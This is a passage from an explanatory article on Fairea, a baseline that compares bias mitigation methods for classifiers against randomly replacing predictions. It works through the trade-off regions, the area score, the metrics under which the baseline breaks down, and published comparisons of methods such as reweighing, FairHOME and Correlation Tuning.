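so M has a smaller gap for the same accuracy. At equal fairness, an SPD of 0.10 requires $m = 1 - 0.10/0.18 = 0.444$, and the accuracy on the line is

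$$0.85 - 0.444\times 0.098 = 0.806.$$

M reduced SPD by 0.08 and lost 2 points of accuracy. Random replacement would have lost 4.4 points for the same reduction, so M is 2.4 points more accurate at the same SPD.

### The five regions

Fairea sorts mitigation methods into five regions of the plot. *MAAT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a mitigation method and evaluates it with Fairea, defines the regions by comparison with the original model. The table shows one invented point in each region, using the same original model as before.

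| Region | Compared with the original model | SPD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | more accurate, smaller gap | 0.12 | 86% |
| Good trade-off | less accurate, smaller gap, above the line | 0.10 | 83% |
| Poor trade-off | less accurate, smaller gap, below the line | 0.10 | 79% |
| Inverted trade-off | more accurate, larger gap | 0.21 | 87% |
| Lose-lose | less accurate, larger gap | 0.20 | 84% |

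Win-win methods do better than the original model on both accuracy and fairness, and lose-lose methods do worse on both. A reader can identify these methods, and those with an inverted trade-off, by comparing them with the original model alone. The baseline is needed only to separate good trade-offs from poor ones.

Without the line, a poor trade-off looks like a success despite the lost accuracy. The example in the table lowers the SPD from 0.18 to 0.10 and accuracy by six points, which a bank under pressure to treat women more equally might accept. But if the bank kept its original model and replaced a random half of its predictions with rejections, it would expect an SPD of 0.09 and an accuracy of 80.1%, both better than the example's.

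The region names vary slightly between papers. In *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023) use "bad" instead of "poor". They also mistakenly write that bias and accuracy both decrease in the inverted region, when methods in that region increase both.

A result in a region with a better name is not always a better result. A classifier with an SPD of 0.179 and an accuracy of 85.1% counts as win-win, although it has barely changed anything. One with an SPD of 0.02 and an accuracy of 84.9% counts only as a good trade-off, yet almost anyone who cares about the gap would prefer it. Counting the results in each region therefore leaves out how far they lie from the region's borders.

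The count also depends on what a study treats as one result. In the MAAT paper, each of 6,300 single training runs is a separate case, while the line is an average over many runs. If the researchers retrained the original, unmitigated model on a new split, its accuracy and SPD would differ a little from their averages, so even that model could land in any of the five regions. Results near the original model therefore deserve less weight.

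### The area score

Fairea also scores each method in the good region. The score is the area of the triangle formed by the baseline and two lines from the method's point, a vertical one down to the baseline and a horizontal one right to the baseline. A larger area means a better trade-off.

For M, the vertical side runs from an accuracy of 0.830 down to 0.806, a length of 0.0236. The horizontal side runs from an SPD of 0.100 to 0.143, a length of 0.0433. The raw score is

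$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.0236\times 0.0433 = 0.00051.$$

The number is hard to interpret because it depends on how long the baseline is. The README in the maxhort repository lists a function that normalises results before the score is calculated, but it gives no formula. One natural choice is to set the original model to 1 and the fully replaced model to 0 on both axes:

$$x = \frac{d}{d_0}, \qquad y = \frac{a-q}{a_0-q}.$$

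Here $x$ is the share of the original gap that remains, and $y$ is the share of the original model's advantage over the constant answer that the method keeps. The baseline becomes the diagonal $y=x$, and both sides of the triangle have length $y-x$. For M, $x = 0.10/0.18 = 0.556$ and $y = 0.078/0.098 = 0.796$. M leaves 56% of the gap in place and keeps 80% of the advantage. Its normalised score is

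$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.796-0.556)^2 = 0.029.$$

The highest possible score is 0.5, for a method that closes the gap completely and loses no accuracy.

Any other linear rescaling of the axes would multiply every area on the plot by the same number, so the choice of scale doesn't affect how methods rank on one plot. It does matter when researchers compare or average scores across datasets. For example, a second original model, on the German Credit data, where 70% of people have the majority label, might have an accuracy of 75% and an SPD of 0.08. A mitigation method that reaches 74.5% and 0.04 halves the gap and keeps 90% of the advantage, which gives it a normalised score of 0.08, nearly three times M's. Its raw score is only 0.00032, lower than M's, because the baseline on German Credit is much shorter.

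Because the score is half the square of the lead over the line, a few large leads can dominate an average. Suppose one method has a lead of 0.2 on each of four datasets, and another has a lead of 0.5 on one dataset and almost none on the other three. The second has the higher average score, 0.031 compared with 0.020, but a user with a new dataset might well prefer the first.

The score also trades accuracy against fairness at a fixed rate, the slope of the baseline, so two methods on a line parallel to the baseline always tie. A classifier with an SPD of 0.05 and an accuracy of 80.3% has the same score as M, 0.029, although its SPD is half of M's and it makes more mistakes. A bank with a legal limit on its SPD, or one that loses a lot of money on each bad loan, would not treat the two as equal.

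A point's score also leaves out some of what the method makes possible. If the bank used M for a random half of its applicants and rejected the rest, it would expect an SPD of 0.05 and an accuracy of 79.1%. The lead over the baseline would be half as large, and the score would fall to a quarter of its value, about 0.007. Fairea uses random replacement as the baseline that methods are compared against, while the trade-off curves of Xian and colleagues include it in what each method can achieve. They do this by adding the constant classifier to every method's results as the left-hand end point before connecting the points.

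### Why only good trade-offs receive a score

Holistic AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI systems, explains the restriction in a tutorial on Fairea by saying that the other four regions already show clearly how a method performs. This is convincing for lose-lose results and poor trade-offs, since a user has no reason to adopt either, but less convincing for win-win results, where a user may have to choose among several good methods.

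Another reason is geometric, since the baseline exists only between the original model and the constant answer. The horizontal line from a win-win point passes above the original model and never meets the baseline, so there is no triangle to measure. The vertical line from an inverted or lose-lose point also misses the baseline, because the gap at that point is larger than the original model's. A point slightly below the baseline can form a triangle, but a larger area would then mean a worse method.

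The restriction cuts the score off at the original model's accuracy. A classifier with an SPD of 0.10 and an accuracy of 84.9% has a normalised score of 0.094. If its accuracy rose to 85.1%, it would move into the win-win region and have no score. A study that averages the scores of good trade-offs would drop one of the method's best results. The average is therefore informative only alongside the number of results in each region.

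### Which answer to substitute

Predictions can also be replaced with labels other than the majority class. The maxhort repository has results for replacing them with 0, with 1, and with a random label. All three strategies multiply the expected gap by $1-m$, because each gives the two groups the same chance of a favourable replacement, but they differ in accuracy. Once every prediction has been replaced, using the same label for everyone gives an accuracy equal to the share of people who have that label in the data, while choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives 50% on any dataset. The table shows these accuracies for five datasets, based on the majority shares that Chen and colleagues report.

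| Dataset | Majority label | Accuracy if everyone gets it | Fair coin | Accuracy if everyone gets the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income of $50,000 or less | 75.2% | 50% | 24.8% |
| Compas | no reoffending | 54.5% | 50% | 45.5% |
| German Credit | good credit | 70.0% | 50% | 30.0% |
| Bank Marketing | no deposit | 87.3% | 50% | 12.7% |
| Mep | not a high user of health care | 82.8% | 50% | 17.2% |

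Compas holds the criminal histories of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and Mep comes from a US survey of medical spending.

Every line starts at the original model, so the line with the highest end point lies above the others all the way along. The majority class therefore gives the strictest baseline of the three. A weighted coin cannot do better, because it sometimes assigns the less common label at random. On the Adult data, a coin that comes up "low income" 75.2% of the time would end at 62.7% accuracy.

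The choice of line can decide whether a method passes. In the Adult example, at an SPD of 0.10, the majority line has an accuracy of 80.6%, the coin line 69.4% and the line for the other label 58.2%. A method with an SPD of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72% would be a good trade-off by the coin line or the line for the other label, but a poor one by the majority line, because it is more than eight points less accurate than random rejection.

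A second drawback of random labels is that their SPD is zero only on average, whereas a constant answer gives exactly zero on every run. With 100 men and 100 women, a fair coin will typically accept a few more of one group than of the other, and the absolute difference in acceptance rates averages about 0.06. If researchers average absolute gaps over many repetitions, the coin-flip baseline stops short of parity, by the most on the smallest test sets.

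The effect of the majority strategy depends on the dataset. On Adult and Bank Marketing, the majority label is unfavourable, so replacing every prediction gives everyone the unfavourable label. On German Credit, it gives everyone a good credit rating, and on Compas it predicts that no defendant will reoffend. On these last two datasets, the strategy reduces the gap by giving the favourable prediction to people who didn't receive it from the original model.

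## When the replacement baseline fails or sets too low a bar

Random replacement gives a usable baseline only if it makes a model both fairer and less accurate. With SPD and accuracy it usually does, so accuracy falls along the baseline as the fairness gap shrinks, and the baseline separates good trade-offs from poor ones. With other metrics, replacing more predictions can leave the gap unchanged, widen it, or improve performance, so the baseline is no longer a sensible minimum for judging methods.

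The table shows what happens to five fairness measures when the bank replaces its original model's predictions with rejections.

| Fairness measure | Original model | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| EOD | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0 |
| ERD | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's (parity is 1) | 0.28 | 0.28 | undefined |
| Gap in precision | 0.09 | 0.09 | undefined |

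### Error rates under a constant answer

Giving everyone the same prediction does not equalize error rates. In the Adult data, predicting a low income for everyone is wrong for the 31% of men and 11% of women who have a high income, so the error rate difference (ERD) is 0.20.

By the mixing result, the gap for the bank's model after replacement (men's error rate minus women's) is

$$(1-m)(0.08) + m(0.20),$$

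which rises steadily with the mutation degree $m$. Accuracy falls over the same range from 88% to 79%, so replacement makes the model worse on both axes.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for logistic regression on Adult, where performance fell and ERD rose as the mutation degree grew. They discarded all 280 of their ERD lines, kept the other 840 lines, and listed the restriction among the threats to their study's validity. Their counts of good trade-offs therefore exclude the metric on which the 17 methods least often improved fairness.

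ERD can fall before it rises. Suppose another model's error rate is 5 points higher for women than for men, a signed gap of $-0.05$. Replacing 20% of its predictions with rejections brings the ERD to zero, because $0.8(-0.05)+0.2(0.20)=0$. Further replacement raises it again, with the higher error rate now among men, until it reaches 0.20 when every prediction is a rejection. On the plot, the line would run left to parity and then turn back to the right, so some levels of ERD would have two accuracies to beat.

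Random labels, one of the replacement strategies in the maxhort repository, would avoid the problem. A fair coin mislabels about half of the men and half of the women, so its ERD is zero on average and the gap shrinks in proportion to $m$. But the line ends at 50% accuracy. A method that halved the bank's ERD, from 0.08 to 0.04, could lose up to 19 points of accuracy and still pass, so few methods would fail.

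### Ratios and precision

Some researchers divide the two acceptance rates instead of subtracting them, a measure known as disparate impact. The bank accepts 7% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of 0.28. If it replaces half of all predictions with "reject", the rates become 3.5% and 12.5%. The difference halves, but the ratio is still 0.28 because replacement multiplies both rates by the same factor. The baseline on this plot is a vertical line, since accuracy falls while measured fairness stays the same. If the bank rejects everyone, the ratio is undefined because both rates are zero.

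The same thing happens with the measure Defrance and colleagues use in ABCFair, the largest relative distance between a group's rate and the overall rate. The bank accepts 16% of all applicants. The men's rate is 56% above that and the women's 56% below, so the violation is 0.56. Changing half of the predictions to rejections lowers the overall rate to 8% but leaves the violation at 0.56.

If the majority label is favourable, replacement does move the ratio. Suppose a model gives a good credit rating to 80% of one group and 70% of another, a ratio of 0.875. Replacing half the predictions with "good credit" raises the rates to 90% and 85%, and the ratio to 0.94. A study that used this ratio with majority-class replacement would therefore have a sloping baseline on German Credit and Compas, but not on Adult, Bank Marketing or Mep.

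One could reply that researchers should simply use SPD. But Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, argued that SPD is the misleading measure here. The gap in acceptance rates has to shrink as a classifier approaches accepting nobody or everybody, even if it ranks people exactly as before. Žliobaitė proposed dividing the gap by the largest one possible at the same overall acceptance rate. If $\pi$ is that rate and $\alpha$ is the favoured group's share of the population, the largest possible gap is

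$$d_{\max} = \min\left(\frac{\pi}{\alpha},\; \frac{1-\pi}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

A classifier reaches this maximum by accepting every member of the favoured group before it accepts anyone else. For the bank, $\pi=0.16$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so $d_{\max}=0.32$ and the normalised gap is $0.18/0.32=0.56$. After the bank replaces a random half of its predictions with rejections, the normalised gap is $0.09/0.16$, still 0.56, so fairness does not improve on this measure.

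Žliobaitė's results on the Adult data show how much the choice can matter. Massaging, one of the methods in the table, changes some training labels before the model is trained. It takes the high-income label from the lowest-ranked men who have it and gives it to an equal number of the highest-ranked women who don't.

| Model | Share accepted | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Normalised gap |
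|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.2% | 84.9% | 0.183 | 0.61 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.4% | 81.9% | 0.135 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression after massaging | 22.1% | 83.5% | 0.069 | 0.21 |

Naive Bayes and logistic regression have almost equal normalised gaps. Naive Bayes looks much fairer on the raw gap alone, largely because it accepts fewer people.

The replacement baseline leads to the same judgement in this case, although it uses the raw gap. In Žliobaitė's data 24.7% of people have a high income, so a line from the logistic regression model ends at 75.3% accuracy, where everyone is rejected. At a gap of 0.135 the line is at 82.4%, half a point above naive Bayes. At a gap of 0.069 it is at 78.9%, 4.6 points below the massaged model. Comparing a method with random rejection partly corrects for the effect that Žliobaitė describes, because it doesn't count any reduction in the gap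 that random rejection would have achieved for the same loss of accuracy.

Replacing predictions at random may not reduce a gap in precision. Of the applicants the bank accepts, 80% of the men and 71% of the women have a high income, a gap of 0.09. Random rejection removes high and low earners from each accepted group in the same proportion, so neither percentage changes. Replacing predictions with acceptances widens the gap. With half replaced, precision is 41% for men and 15% for women, a gap of 0.26. With all replaced, precision equals the share of high earners in each group, and the gap is 0.20.

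The exponentiated gradient reduction has a similar limit. Agarwal and colleagues note that it handles a fairness definition only if the classifier does not affect which people the definition averages over, which rules out equal precision. Equal error rates meet this condition, but giving everyone the same answer still leaves a gap when the groups have different shares of high earners. The baseline runs in a straight line to parity only if the metric compares averages over fixed sets of people and those averages are equal when everyone gets the same answer.

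### Performance metrics that rise or stay flat

For the baseline to work, replacing predictions also has to lower measured performance, but some of the six one-class metrics that Chen and colleagues dropped do not get worse. The next table gives five of the six for the bank, again replacing predictions with rejections. Recall is the share of a class that the model identifies correctly.

| Performance metric | Original model | Half replaced | All replaced |
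|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on low earners | 95.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Precision on high earners | 78.1% | 78.1% | undefined |
| Precision on low earners | 89.9% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Recall on high earners | 59.5% | 29.8% | 0% |
| F1-score on high earners | 67.6% | 43.1% | 0% |

Recall on the majority class (here, low earners) gives the worst result because it puts the useless policy of rejecting everyone in the best corner of the plot.

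Random rejection doesn't change precision on high earners, the share of loans that go to people who earn enough, so the baseline is a horizontal line at 78.1%. A method that reduces the SPD has to keep precision at least that high. This is a demanding test, because random rejection harms the bank only by reducing the number of loans, which precision doesn't measure.

The other metrics in the table and the sixth, the F1-score on low earners, all fall as the bank replaces more predictions. A baseline for them is possible, at least in this example, so excluding all six was stricter than necessary. The exclusion is a drawback when a user cares about one class in particular. Chen and colleagues themselves give the example of an advertiser who wants to reach people with low incomes and needs high precision on that class.

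The replacement baseline can fail even when performance is measured by plain accuracy. If a model is less accurate than giving everyone the same answer, replacing its predictions with that answer raises accuracy and closes the fairness gap at the same time. On Bank Marketing, this would happen to any model with an accuracy below 87.3%, such as one that contacts many unlikely clients in order to miss fewer likely ones.

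### How the dataset changes the test

A mitigation method that closes the whole gap passes if its accuracy stays above the majority share. How much accuracy it can lose depends on how far the original model's accuracy exceeds that share, which varies widely between datasets. The original accuracies below are illustrative.

| | Bank Marketing | Compas |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 87.3% | 54.5% |
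| Original accuracy (illustrative) | 90% | 66% |
| Loss allowed for closing the whole gap | 2.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Loss allowed for closing half of it | 1.35 points | 5.75 points |

A method that halves the gap and loses three points of accuracy is a poor trade-off on Bank Marketing and a good one on Compas. A study that adds up good trade-offs across datasets therefore gives a pass on a lenient test the same weight as a pass on a strict one.

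Chen and colleagues found that methods had the worst trade-offs on Bank Marketing, their most imbalanced dataset, and did well on Compas, their most balanced. (Their discussion gives Bank Marketing's majority share as 82.8%, but their list of datasets gives that figure for Mep.) They attribute the difference to balanced data being easier to classify. Part of it may come from the test instead, since the same loss of accuracy is a much larger share of the allowance on Bank Marketing. Their totals can't show whether it does, because they also include metrics such as MCC, on which a constant answer scores zero however common the majority label is.

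The baseline allows the same loss of accuracy for closing half of a small gap as for closing half of a large one. For a model with 85% accuracy on Adult, the limit is 4.9 points. If the original SPD is 0.18, a method can lose that much accuracy to reduce SPD by 0.09. If the original SPD is 0.02, a method that loses almost 4.9 points to reduce it by only 0.01 still counts as a good trade-off, though few users would agree.

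A better original model also makes the test easier to pass. Starting from 85% accuracy on Adult, a method that closes the fairness gap can lose up to 9.8 points of accuracy and still pass, but starting from 80% it can lose only 4.8. Two researchers can test the same method on the same data, find the same loss of accuracy, and still put the method in different regions because one started with a stronger classifier.

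### Beating the line without skill

Anyone with a list of predictions and a source of random numbers can reach any point on the baseline. A method that does no better therefore adds nothing, and one that does slightly better may not add much. Defrance and colleagues describe the line as a baseline for the "worst possible" trade-off. Classifiers can and do land below it, so the phrase is too strong if taken literally, but it fairly describes how low a bar the line sets.

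For the bank, accuracy on Fairea's line is 79% plus half the SPD, or 84.5% at an SPD of 0.11. In the earlier example, raising the bank's shared cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 gave the same SPD with an accuracy of 86.5%. Under Fairea's rules, that stricter lending policy is a good trade-off, two points above the line, although it corrects no bias. Classifier R, with an SPD of 0.10 and an accuracy of 85%, is also one point above the line, but a random mixture of two stricter cut-offs is more accurate and has a lower SPD.

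Even cruder policies pass if the bank can use each applicant's sex. It could keep its decisions about men and lend to 18 more women, drawn at random from the 93 it had rejected. It would then accept 25% of each group, but on average only about one of those 18 women would have a high income. Or it could keep its decisions about women and randomly reject 18 of the 25 men it had accepted.

| Policy | SPD | Accuracy |
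|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone (end of the baseline) | 0 | 79.0% |
| Accept 18 more women at random | 0 | 80.2% |
| Reject 18 accepted men at random | 0 | 82.6% |

Both lotteries end above the baseline, so Fairea would class both as good trade-offs, even though neither uses any new information about who can repay a loan. The lottery that accepts more women is close to the policy that Hardt and colleagues used to criticise statistical parity.

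At an SPD of zero, the bank's baseline is 79% accuracy, well below the theoretical limit of 90%. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that under exact statistical parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their shares of favourable labels. For the bank that difference is 0.20, which gives the 90% limit derived earlier for groups of equal size. The constant answer's error rates add up to 0.42, which gives the baseline's 79%. The limit assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's income, and no real model will reach it.

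A constant answer can set too low a bar even when no other deterministic classifier reaches parity. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only two deterministic classifiers with exact parity are "accept everyone" and "reject everyone", each wrong half of the time. A classifier that makes some decisions at random also has exact parity but is wrong only three-eighths of the time.

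Recent methods beat the baseline so often that it hardly separates them. In the tests reported by *FITNESS* (2023), the FITNESS method beat it in 96.7% of cases and its closest rival, MAAT, did so in 91.3%. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.9% for its own method. The two papers ran separate tests, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. A high percentage also doesn't show whether a method typically finished just above the baseline or far above it. Defrance and colleagues credit Cruz and Hardt with a stronger reference, the best trade-off available from setting a separate cut-off for each group on a good model.

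### The case for keeping it as a minimum

The usual defence of the line is that it marks a minimum, not a target. Chen and colleagues describe it as something that "any reasonable bias mitigation method" should surpass. An easy minimum can still be useful, as long as researchers don't treat passing it as evidence of a good method.

The replacement baseline is also easy to apply. It requires no retraining, no access to the model's scores or features, and no sensitive attribute except to measure the gap afterwards. The lotteries above need each applicant's sex at the moment of decision, so a bank that doesn't have that information, or may not use it, can't run either one. It can still replace predictions blindly, so missing data doesn't justify using a mitigation method that does worse than blind replacement. An outside tester can't apply the shared cut-off to a system that returns only yes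 or no, and blind replacement may then be the only simple comparison left.

Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, except on imbalanced data. On Bank Marketing, the baseline reaches parity by predicting that no client will sign up for a deposit. Accuracy falls only slightly, but the predictions no longer help a marketing department choose whom to call. The department might reasonably prefer a method that closes the gap and still finds most of the likely clients, even if it loses four points of accuracy and so fails the test. Repeating the comparison with balanced accuracy makes sense in such cases, because any constant prediction then scores only 50%.

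Many methods have failed even this easy test. When Hort and colleagues introduced Fairea and applied it to 12 widely studied methods, 15% of cases had a worse trade-off than random replacement, and in another 34% the method reduced accuracy and increased bias.

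## What studies using the replacement baseline found

Hort and colleagues judged a method to have "poor effectiveness" in 49% of cases, made up of the 15% below the line and the 34% that lost on both axes. The other 51% include any cases in which accuracy rose but the gap between groups widened, so they were not all successes. The study tested 12 methods, all from machine learning research, and used only two pairs of metrics, accuracy with SPD and accuracy with AOD. Chen and colleagues later extended the test to methods from software engineering and to many more metrics.

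### The comparison of 17 methods

Chen and colleagues made eight tasks by pairing five datasets with sensitive attributes, such as Adult with sex and Adult with race. They used seven learning algorithms on each task: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. They applied each mitigation method 50 times to each of the 56 combinations of task and algorithm, each time randomly splitting the data into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Optimized pre-processing, which learns a random transformation of the features and labels, ran on only six tasks because the AIF360 toolkit doesn't support it for the other two.

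The 17 methods include only 12 distinct procedures, three of which appear in more than one version. Reject-option classification, for example, counts as three methods, tuned separately to reduce SPD, AOD and EOD.

Before using the baseline, Chen and colleagues looked at accuracy and fairness separately. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations of method, task and algorithm. SPD improved significantly in 59% of them, EOD in 52%, AOD in 50% and ERD in 24%. The methods therefore lowered accuracy more often than they improved any one of the four fairness metrics.

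The study then compared every run with the 840 usable baselines, which pair three fairness metrics (SPD, AOD and EOD) with five performance metrics. Overall, 25% of cases were lose-lose, meaning the model would have been fairer and performed better without mitigation.

Reweighing had the best results. It was win-win in 27% of cases and a good trade-off in another 50%, so it beat the baseline in 77% of cases. It was lose-lose in 12%. Chen and colleagues suggest that it does well because it doesn't change the features or labels, which avoids adding noise.

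Calibrated equalized odds post-processing did worst when tuned to a weighted mix of false negative and false positive rates. That version beat the baseline in 13% of cases and was lose-lose in 68%. The procedure starts from calibrated scores (a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance) and changes some of a model's decisions at random to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

The overall lose-lose share of 25% depends on which methods are included. Calibrated equalized odds appears in three versions, so it has three times the weight of reweighing. Removing only the weighted version would lower the share to about 22%.

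### Beating the baseline often and coming first

Chen and colleagues also looked for the best method in each scenario (a combination of task, algorithm and metric pair). They averaged each method's 50 runs, ranked any win-win result above any good trade-off, and ordered the good trade-offs by Fairea's area score.

Fairway came first most often, in 30% of scenarios. It removes ambiguous examples from the training data and then searches for a model that is both accurate and fair. The disparate impact remover, which adjusts feature values while keeping each group's members in the same order, came first in 27%. Reweighing came first in only 13%, although it beat the baseline in 77% of cases. Users who can try only one method may prefer reweighing for its consistency, but those with time to test several can find the best one for their own data.

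Fairway was the only winner in fewer than 30% of scenarios, because the 30% figure includes ties. The methods' percentages add up to more than 230%, so scenarios averaged more than two winners each. Ties are common because win-win results have no area score, so methods that achieve a win-win in the same scenario share first place.

The method that won most often also changed from task to task. Optimized pre-processing came first in 77% of scenarios on Compas with sex as the protected attribute, but in none on Adult or German Credit. A version of calibrated equalized odds tuned to false negative rates came first in 57% of scenarios on Bank Marketing, but in no more than 3% on any other task. Someone choosing a method by its overall record would have overlooked the most frequent winner on Bank Marketing.

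The results also varied with the learning algorithm and the sensitive attribute. Good trade-offs made up 39% of cases with logistic regression and 27% with a random forest. On the Adult dataset, poor trade-offs made up 15% of cases when the attribute was sex and 8% when it was race, although the people in the data were the same.

### How the metric decides the verdict

A method can rank among the best on one fairness metric and among the worst on another. Chen and colleagues ranked the 17 methods on each fairness metric for every combination of task and algorithm, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks. The table shows the average ranks for five of the methods.

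| Method | SPD | AOD | EOD | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Reweighing | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reject-option classification, tuned for SPD | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Calibrated equalized odds, weighted version | 14 | 15 | 14 | 5 |

Learned fair representations has the best average rank of all 17 methods on SPD and the worst on ERD. (Chen and colleagues describe it as 15th of 17 on ERD, but 15 is its average rank, and no other method's average is higher than 13.) It also significantly reduced performance, with a large effect, in 89% of the scenarios they examined.

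The weighted version of calibrated equalized odds shows the reverse pattern: it has the worst average rank on SPD, AOD and EOD, but ties for the best on ERD. The region counts leave out ERD, so its 13% success rate excludes the only fairness metric on which it did well. However, a good rank on ERD may not mean much improvement, since ERD fell significantly in only 24% of combinations of method, task and algorithm.

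Reject-option classification is a cleaner test because only the metric it targets changes between versions. The table shows how often two of these versions were lose-lose when performance was measured by accuracy.

| Version | Lose-lose on SPD | Lose-lose on AOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for SPD | 1.3% | 22.6% |
| Tuned for AOD | 32.0% | 17.3% |

A researcher who tuned the method for SPD and plotted only SPD would report almost no failures, but plotting the same decisions with AOD on the horizontal axis would show failures more than a fifth of the time.

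This happened even though SPD and AOD usually move together. Across all the methods, their changes had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But a correlation across many methods doesn't guarantee that the metrics agree for a particular method, especially one designed to reduce only one of the gaps, so reporting only one of them could mislead.

A method's rank also depends on the performance metric. Reject-option classification tuned for EOD had an average rank of 2 on macro-recall, also called balanced accuracy, and 11 on accuracy. A bank that wants to find high earners could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion about it from a bank that wants the fewest mistakes overall.

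When Chen and colleagues paired accuracy with AOD, 42% of cases across all methods beat the baseline, the lowest share for any pair of metrics. With balanced accuracy and SPD, 59% did. (They report the difference as 12 points, but these percentages differ by 17.) Accuracy with AOD was one of the two pairs in the 2021 study, so the choice of metrics may partly explain that study's unfavorable result.

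### FairHOME and Correlation Tuning

More recent methods have higher success rates against the same kind of baseline. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FairHOME, which changes a model's decisions without retraining it. Suppose the bank's model takes sex and race as inputs. When a non-white woman applies, FairHOME makes three copies of her application, changing only sex and race, to describe a non-white man, a white woman and a white man. The model classifies all four versions, and the bank rejects her only if the model rejects more than half of them.

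The method depends on the model using these attributes. If the bank had left sex and race out of the inputs, all four versions would be the same and FairHOME would have no effect.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested FairHOME on six datasets with four learning algorithms. They measured intersectional fairness, which compares subgroups such as white women and non-white men. FairHOME reduced the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup acceptance rates from 0.195 to 0.116 on average, while accuracy fell from 79.4% to 79.1%.

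FairHOME produced a win-win or good trade-off in 87.7% of cases, while seven other methods did so in 34.4% to 81.0%. It produced a lose-lose result in 3.8% of cases, compared with 6.4% to 29.2% for the others. On the Compas dataset, it beat the baseline in 99.9% of cases.

Xiao and colleagues also used the baseline to test their method, Correlation Tuning, which changes the recorded group of some people in the training data. In the bank's data, 31 of the 100 men and 11 of the 100 women have a high income. Relabelling $k$ of those men as women removes the link between sex and income if

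$$\frac{31-k}{100-k} = \frac{11+k}{100+k},$$

which gives $k \approx 12.7$. After about 13 such changes, roughly 21% of each group has a high income, which is also the share that reweighing produces. The features and income labels stay as they were, and the method leaves the test data alone.

This version beat the baseline in 79.2% of cases. A second version, which searches for the number of changes that best balances performance and fairness, beat it in 79.9%, the figure reported earlier. MirrorFair came next, at 76.7%. It trains a second model on data in which everyone's sensitive attribute is reversed, then combines the two models' predictions. Xiao and colleagues ran significance tests on the reductions in bias but not on these percentages, so a lead of about three points is weak evidence that Correlation Tuning makes better trade-offs than MirrorFair.

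### What a share of cases measures

A method's share of cases in a region depends on which cases the researchers tested. MAAT, which combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness, beat the baseline in 91.3% of cases in the FITNESS paper. It was also one of the seven methods compared with FairHOME, none of which beat the baseline in more than 81.0% of cases. MAAT's success rate was at least ten points lower in the second set of tests, so FairHOME's 87.7% and reweighing's 77%, which also come from different tests, can't be used to rank those two methods.

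The number of cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Chen, Li and colleagues got FairHOME's 14,400 cases from 480 runs by judging each run on 30 pairs of metrics. Many of these judgements are near-duplicates. In the comparison of 17 methods, the rank correlation was 0.96 between changes in MCC and in the averaged F1-score, and 0.91 between changes in AOD and in EOD. The runs also reuse the same few datasets, so even thousands of cases are weak evidence of how a method would do on a new dataset.

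The share of cases in which a method beats the baseline also doesn't measure how far the method reduced the gap. Chen, Li and colleagues tried a version of FairHOME that also adjusts other features related to sex or race, which might include occupation. It cut the largest gap in acceptance rates by 61%, compared with 41% for the standard version, but it beat the baseline less often, in 80.4% of cases. It did less to equalize true positive rates, which counted against it on other metric pairs. A bank concerned only with acceptance rates might still choose it over the standard version.

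Finally, a share for one sensitive attribute doesn't measure a method's effect on the others. Xiao and colleagues also measured bias on the attribute that a method was not treating. Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial training examples to balance the groups, increased SPD on the untreated attribute by 97% on average. Correlation Tuning changed it by less than 1%.

### Counting Pareto-optimal points instead

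Two of Fairea's creators, Hort and Sarro, also worked on FairRF, but d'Alosio and colleagues judged FairRF by how many points it had on the joint Pareto frontier rather than against the replacement baseline. FairRF flips the sensitive attribute for a random share of the training data and tunes a random forest's settings, searching for models with high accuracy and low SPD.

In tests on Adult, Compas and German Credit, FairRF had more frontier points than FairHOME for every combination of performance and intersectional fairness metrics. This result is less decisive because each FairRF run contributes a set of models to the comparison, while each FairHOME run contributes only one.

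One of the fairness metrics is also doubtful. d'Alosio and colleagues define average intersectional SPD with a formula that averages the subgroups' acceptance rates, not the differences between them. Under that formula, a bank that accepted half of every subgroup would score 0.5, while one that rejected everyone would get a perfect 0. If their code follows the formula, the metric rewards models for accepting fewer people.

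Their published averages make it possible to apply the replacement baseline anyway, at least for accuracy and SPD. On German Credit with sex, a tuned random forest had an accuracy of 75.4% and an SPD of 0.061. FairRF had 74.9% and 0.046. With a majority share of 70%, the accuracy of the baseline at FairRF's SPD is

$$0.700 + (0.754-0.700)\times\frac{0.046}{0.061} = 0.741,$$

so FairRF is a good trade-off, 0.8 points above the line.

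The same calculation, with the majority shares from Chen and colleagues' list of datasets, puts FairRF in the win-win region on four of the eight tasks and in the good region on three. On the eighth, Compas with race, it is more accurate than the random forest and has the same SPD. The margin is sometimes tiny, as on Bank Marketing, where FairRF is only about a tenth of a point above the line. FairRF also optimises both accuracy and SPD, so these results show it at its best.

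### Language models and conventional methods

Some researchers now use large language models to make the same kinds of predictions. They turn each person's record into a sentence, add some labelled examples to the prompt and ask the model for a label. To reduce bias, they control which examples they include, for instance by using equal numbers of men and women.

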